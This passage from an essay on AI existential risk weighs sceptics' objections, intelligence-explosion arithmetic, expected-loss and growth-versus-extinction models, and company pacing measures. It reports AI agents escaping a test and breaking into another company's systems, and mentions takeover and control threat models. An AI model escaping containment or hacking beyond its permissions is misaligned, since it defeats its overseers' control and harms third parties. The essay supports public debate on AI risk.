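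A more important part of the reply is that AI companies use AI themselves, face little regulation, and have staff who are skilled at using it. The AI Futures Project expects these companies, along with governments and armed forces, to matter far more than hospitals.

The break-ins of summer 2026 also count against the claim that risks arise only from deployment. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) describes swarms of OpenAI's agents hacking into another company's systems in July. The agents had escaped from a test, so the harm came from development. The companies' response is the kind of adaptation Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it came only after the break-ins.

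Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI without aligning it. They wrote in 2025 that this didn't "even seem particularly hard". That looks too optimistic now that two leading companies have failed to contain their own models. But these failures don't show that control is impossible, since better security might have prevented them.

They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, partly because intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. This seems right, since an AI could be better than people at everything that matters in a conflict even if nobody could give its intelligence a number.

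Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI could prove them wrong, and they now give that possibility more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improving AI. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a gradual loss of influence, but it would protect them much less against what an AI might do inside the company that built it.

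### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He points out that ordinary growth would be too slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

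Those who expect an intelligence explosion often assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Real growth of this kind tends to stop. In a famous model from 1960, which extrapolated past growth, the world's population becomes infinite by 2026.

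Thorstad gives several reasons why AI's growth would slow down too:

- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put vastly more money and staff into research whose productivity fell eighteenfold.
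- One slow step can hold up the whole process. Faster software does not make it quicker to build a chip factory or a power station.
- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains.

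Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion by themselves, though. Suppose that whenever AI's ability doubles, AI research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling requires *k* times as much research. Each doubling then takes *k* ÷ 2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months and *k* is 1.5, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months, and even an endless series of doublings would be over in

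12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

If *k* is 3, the next two take 18 months and 27 months, and the fifth takes about five years. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but in this model only a *k* below 2 leads to an explosion. Nobody has reliably measured *k* for research done by AI. Physical limits would eventually push it up, but that might happen only after AI had far surpassed people.

The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because a steady rise in a chess player's Elo rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten.

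Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR has since provided a candidate, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. But AI companies used far more computing power each year to achieve that growth, so it does not show that AI is improving itself. The direct evidence of self-improvement from METR and Epoch AI is mixed.

Informed opinion has settled between Thorstad and the people he criticises. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews philosophers' objections and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities quickly in ways that matter for safety. In the November debate, Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, the more sceptical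 of the two, gave it about 20%. Thorstad's arguments are a good reason not to treat an explosion as nearly certain, but they no longer justify dismissing it.

The argument for alarm also doesn't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's version needs AI that is better than the best humans at a few tasks that bring power, however long that AI took to develop. A large number of AI workers could also make up for a lack of genius in each one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the view that a decade or more might separate AI that can automate all research from superintelligence.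 Governments would have a much better chance to respond in ten years than in ten months, but they would still have to use the time well.

### How far off is AGI?

Sceptics often say that AGI is too distant to worry about. In the podcast interviews analysed in *Why They Disagree*, ten speakers argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while two cited physical obstacles to a fast takeover and one cited bottlenecks in self-improvement. LeCun has given the most specific reasons. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI still needed to learn from its senses how the physical world works, have a consistent memory and plan its actions. He had earlier told the *Financial Times* that AI models were then less intelligent than a cat.

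Results from 2026 have made several versions of this objection outdated. AI has solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, so it can do more than recombine what people have already written. Its results on METR's tasks show that it can also carry out long plans, at least on a computer. The claim that AGI must be many decades away has also become hard to defend, since even Erdil, who argued the more cautious side in November, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

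Other arguments against alarm remain plausible. Today's methods may never produce AGI on their own, although companies can now use AI to help look for new ones. AI still falls short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, and it is much better at solving problems with checkable answers than at deciding which problems are worth solving. Robots are further behind. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, a task that is easy for most people. LeCun's comparison of AI with a cat is out of date for reasoning, but it may still be fair for moving around an unfamiliar house.

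The objection that AGI is far off is strongest when "every mental task" means literally every task. But most of the argument for alarm doesn't require AI that capable, and 2040 or 2050 is well within the lifetime of most people alive today. If AGI is distant, the risk would be lower mainly because researchers would have more time to learn how to control it.

### Can anyone put a number on it?

Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions in 2025 without attaching probabilities to them. They think technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society, and their example is a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 of the years up to 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say it mostly got the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. A good record of predicting benchmark scores therefore does not show that someone can predict a catastrophe.

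This is a serious criticism of precise figures, but it applies equally to very low ones. If nobody can estimate the risk, LeCun has no better grounds for putting it below 0.01% than Hinton has for putting it at 10%. The criticism also conflicts with Thorstad's view that an intelligence explosion deserves a low probability until its advocates produce strong evidence. His view assumes that a low probability is the right starting point. Someone who reasons from the fact that humans displaced many less intelligent species will start with a higher one, and no experiment can show which starting point is right.

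Narayanan and Kapoor also use probability when they say that, in their view, the "median outcome" is that AI will be a normal technology. Half of the possibilities lie on each side of a median, so a person could agree with them about the typical future and still think there was a 10% chance of catastrophe. To show that the risk is small, they would also need to argue about the unlikely outcomes.

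### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Zador and LeCun wrote that fear of a robot takeover distracts people from more likely dangers, such as weapons and lost jobs. If they are right, people who read about extinction should become less worried about everyday harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI does today. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed different groups headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described present harms such as reproducing social biases, or emphasised AI's benefits. They then asked participants how concerned they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever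 headlines they had read, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have wanted to defend talk of extinction. Hoes announced the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this wording suggests any bias she had was against such talk.

The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, so they did not test whether months of news about extinction would reduce interest in other problems. Survey respondents can also say they worry about every problem at once, while parliaments, newspapers and foundations have to divide limited time, space and money among them. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present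 problems.

Thorstad writes that the idea of an intelligence explosion helped to shift charitable giving from causes such as global health towards preventing existential catastrophe. If the danger is imaginary, that shift is a real loss, but the money came from fighting disease and poverty, not from work on biased or unreliable AI. The claim that alarm distracts from AI's present harms seems wrong about the public's worries, at least in the short run, and nobody has properly tested it on the institutions that decide what to do.

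### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

An essay in Undark asked why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the warnings about it. One answer it gave is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat is much easier for them than dealing with the harm their products already do. In September 2026, Barrett similarly called the chief executives' apocalyptic talk a "misdirection play" and objected that they describe the danger as if they were bystanders and someone else should prevent it.

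Warnings might also help companies shape the law. A large company can afford licences and safety tests that would ruin a small competitor, so it may gain from regulation that it appears to accept as a sacrifice.

These are good reasons to give little weight to what chief executives say. If an executive would have issued the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger or of safety. A self-interested warning can still be true, as it would have been if a tobacco company had warned people about smoking to hurt a rival.

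The case for alarm does not depend on what AI companies say. Turing and Good had no commercial interest in AI, university researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave the same median estimate of the risk as industry researchers, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he called fears of extinction "preposterous", as Business Insider reported, and Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's estimate, sells the chips AI runs on. Some safety organisations depend on donors who believe in the danger. People with no obvious stake also disagree about the danger. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five academics answered that question for The Conversation. Three said no, and none of the five reported current funding from an AI company. Looking at motives can help people decide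 whom to ignore, but not whether the danger is real.

### The costs of alarm

Policies meant to prevent a catastrophe can do harm, especially if the catastrophe was never likely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. To guard against superintelligence, a government might restrict the most capable AI to a few companies or agencies. That could be the wrong response if the real dangers are criminals, inequality and the abuse of power, because many people would need good AI to defend themselves and nobody should have too much control over it.

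Kapoor and colleagues give examples of what people lose when they resist useful AI. Self-driving cars face opposition even though they are safer than human drivers, and some rules prevent people from getting legal advice from AI. The largest loss could be in medicine. If AI can find treatments that people would have missed, patients will die if its development is delayed.

The harm from a delay depends on what is delayed. Restricting the use of existing AI takes away benefits immediately. Pausing the development of more capable AI does less immediate harm, because hospitals and companies could spend the pause adopting what they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor cannot easily deny this, since they think adoption is the slow part. If organisations need decades to make use of AI, a six-month pause in training new models should not delay them much. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the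 pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake.

They also want faster ways to test drugs, because AI may speed up the discovery of new medicines without shortening the years of clinical trials that follow. A government could adopt that reform and still slow the development of the most capable models, because the two policies, though often presented as opposites, act on different stages of the process.

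Concentrated control is the more troubling drawback, since it could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. A law that left two or three licensed companies in charge of the most capable AI might reduce the chance of an accident but make it easier for a small group to seize power. Letting everyone have such AI would avoid that danger but give terrorists the same tools. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do, so they favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents. This would help against most forms of misuse, but less against an AI that could defeat every defence people had prepared.

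Alarm can also produce bad law. Narayanan and Kapoor find it credible that existing rules on high-risk AI are so burdensome that they could lead to "runaway bureaucracy". But their prediction that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly and safely relies on such rules, so their objection can only be to badly designed regulation.

These drawbacks don't make a catastrophe less likely, but they count against some precautions much more than others. Requiring companies to report break-ins and admit outside testers would delay few medical benefits and give nobody a monopoly. A licensing system that protected the largest companies would be far more dangerous, partly because it would be hard to undo. Unlike a six-month pause, which ends by itself, it could last for decades because the companies that profit from it would have every reason to defend it.

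## How much concern a given probability warrants

Whether a precaution is worth its drawbacks depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × loss

About eight billion people are alive today. Counting only them, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 10% chance is an expected loss of 800 million. Extinction would kill everyone, and multiplying those deaths by their probability lets us compare an unlikely disaster with a likely one. Countries have reported about seven million deaths from Covid-19, so by this measure a 1% chance of extinction is more than ten times as bad as that pandemic.

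The total is far larger if future generations count. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then also prevent ten trillion lives, so a 1% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 100 billion lives, and a one-in-a-million chance would mean an expected loss of ten million. Philosophers disagree about whether to count people who may never exist, because someone who is never born suffers no harm. The disagreement matters most when the probability is tiny, since at 1% or 10% the expected loss is huge whether or not those people are counted.

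Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but the value of a remedy depends on how much it reduces the risk. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% saves as many expected lives as eliminating a 1% risk.

### Risk per year and official limits

A 10% risk over a century is much less urgent than a 10% risk over a decade. If the risk is the same every year, a total probability *P* over *n* years implies

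yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

which gives about 0.1% a year for the century and 1% a year for the decade. The real risk would hardly be constant. If most of the danger came in the few years after AGI arrived, a forecast of 10% this century could mean almost no risk for a while and then several per cent a year.

Safety regulators also measure risk by the year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which first worked out its limits for nuclear power stations, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

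| Chance of extinction by AI | Yearly risk, if constant | Compared with the British limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| 1% over a century | 1 in 10,000 | Equal |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts, 2022) | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times |
| 10% over a century | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| 10% over a decade | 1 in 100 | 100 times |

Even the superforecasters' figure is about 50 times too high to be broadly acceptable. Aviation rules are stricter still, requiring aircraft makers to show that any single failure condition that would destroy the plane is likely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A risk of 1% a year is about one in a million per hour, a thousand times that limit.

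The comparison is imperfect. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident from tests of components and records of past faults, whereas the figures for AI are people's judgments. A limit on individual risk also assumes that society survives the accident. Regulators are stricter when many people would die together. The Health and Safety Executive considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. It has no limit for an accident that kills eight billion, but such a limit would presumably be far lower. However, AI might also save many lives, which could justify accepting more risk, just as a patient with a fatal disease may sensibly accept a risk that no healthy person would take.

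### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises living standards by *g* = 10% for each year of use, and each year also carries a probability δ that everybody dies. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers' figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If δ is 1%, the cost is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should never start. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", but they show how a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision.

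As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. With δ at 1%, society should stop using AI when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit. Society would then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and each doubling closes half of the remaining gap to it. Society would then stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

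Jones's fuller model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. It gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| What AI delivers if all goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little to welfare when γ is 2. The average American already has six-sevenths of the most welfare consumption can provide, so gaining the last seventh would justify at most a 14% risk. After discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1%. The welfare from longer lives has no such ceiling, which is why longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much. Giving the future more weight strengthens both effects. With much less discounting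 and γ still at 2, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% for infinite consumption alone but rises to 91% if AI also doubles lifespans.

AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is therefore almost equal to the highest acceptable risk for γ = 2 if AI brings only wealth, and far below it if AI also doubles lifespans. The comparison is rough because the researchers' figure includes severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than the limits in the table.

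Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further than Jones. Considering only people now alive, he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Someone who has 40 years left, or 400 if AI goes well, gains life expectancy at any risk below 90%. But according to an *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post, this analysis leaves out other important factors, including the perspective of minimising existential risk.

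Delaying AI is usually an alternative to gambling now or never building it, and Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if it makes AI safer. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it for a year would save lives on balance if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom often favours a short wait. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his advice to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

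In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei described the trade-off as accepting 9% growth instead of 10% to insure against the risks. By Jones's rule, giving up that percentage point of growth for a year would be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by more than 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17, percentage points.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

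In his main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction, which will either happen or pass within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the best annual spending to 29.5% of output.

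Jones then varied the assumptions at random in ten million simulations. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, it was zero, which happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is cut from 1% to 0.1% or if the spending is a fifth as effective.

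How much spending is justified therefore depends on which forecast is used. In 2022 AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%, which would justify very heavy spending in this model. Superforecasters put it at 0.03%, which would justify none unless the model counted future generations. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones's result is a good argument that society may be spending far too little, but the 15.8% figure is no more reliable than the guesses it is based on.

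*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by the economists Growiec and Prettner in which a higher risk of catastrophe makes people more impatient, so they invest less in preventing it. Faster technological progress can also reduce the total risk by bringing safety measures sooner, according to research described in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025).

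### Acting on guesses

Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can assign useful probabilities to unprecedented events. If they are right, multiplying such a probability by the world's eight billion people gives a result that is still a guess. Other ways to decide how much concern is warranted each have difficulties too.

At the 1992 Rio summit on the environment, governments adopted a version of the precautionary principle under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much to spend on such measures. A stronger version would forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe. It could forbid stopping AI development as well as continuing it, since a world without advanced AI might fail to prevent a pandemic, or a less careful country might build the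 AI instead.

Another rule is to ignore very small probabilities, so that people don't base decisions on fantastic stories about trillions of lives. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the next day. But whether a risk counts as very small depends on how one divides it up. A danger of 1 in 1,000 per century is only about 1 in 100,000 per year, so a government could ignore it every year and still face the full risk over the century. The rule also gives no reason to ignore a risk of 1% or 10%.

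A more practical approach is to look for measures that are worth their cost across the whole range of estimates. Take the sceptics (0.12%) and the concerned participants (20%) in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Suppose both groups agreed that some measure would remove a twentieth of the risk of existential catastrophe, and valued avoiding one at $10 million a person. The measure would be worth

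sceptics: 0.12% × 1/20 × $10 million = $600 per person

concerned: 20% × 1/20 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

Both the concerned group and the less concerned group should support a measure that costs $100 per person. At $5,000 per person, only the concerned group should. Reporting rules and outside testing are probably among the cheap measures, while a halt of many years may not be. This approach can't settle the disagreement over a long halt, but it allows other measures to go ahead in the meantime.

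### Who may take the risk

A gamble can be worth taking on average and still be wrong to impose on people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and finds Bostrom's position abhorrent, complains that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström himself lives to 65.

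The Health and Safety Executive's safety limits allow ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, partly because workers are paid for a job they chose. An AI company's staff are in a similar position to those workers, but almost everyone else is in the position of the public.

The risk worth accepting also varies from person to person. In Jones's simple model with γ = 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. The limit is 4% for someone with half that consumption and 0.8% for someone with twice as much.

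The companies' incentives make matters worse, because they keep much of the profit and bear little of the loss. If a 1% risk of death is valued at $100,000 a person, the cost of imposing it on 340 million Americans is $34 trillion, many times what Anthropic is worth. No company could pay that much in compensation, and there would be no survivors to claim it if humanity went extinct.

Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since one person could block a technology that others need to stay alive. A vote is the usual substitute, and most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that they wanted AI to slow down or stop. But an American law would also decide the matter for future generations and for seven billion people elsewhere, who could not vote on it. This is a reason to seek international agreement, but it hardly justifies leaving the decision to a few companies in the meantime.

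### What the companies have done

Employees of AI companies had begun asking for restraint before Coxon resigned. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also paused some model launches. As an experiment,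 it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The waiting periods would do more if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

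| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The last row comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's. They point out that Amodei had earlier hoped for an extra year or two, and that a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse, while it waits.

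In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

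Someone who puts the chance of things going very badly at 25% may still have a reason to keep building AI. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explains why with invented numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when a rival does, then Anthropic stopping alone doubles the risk, from 20% to 40%. But every company can believe this about itself, and if they all do, they all keep racing, even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

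OpenAI addressed the problem of rivals the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

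OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test, and says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the proposed limits, unlike that pause, are meant to work before anything goes wrong. Until OpenAI names a threshold, nobody can tell whether the limits would ever stop it from training a model.
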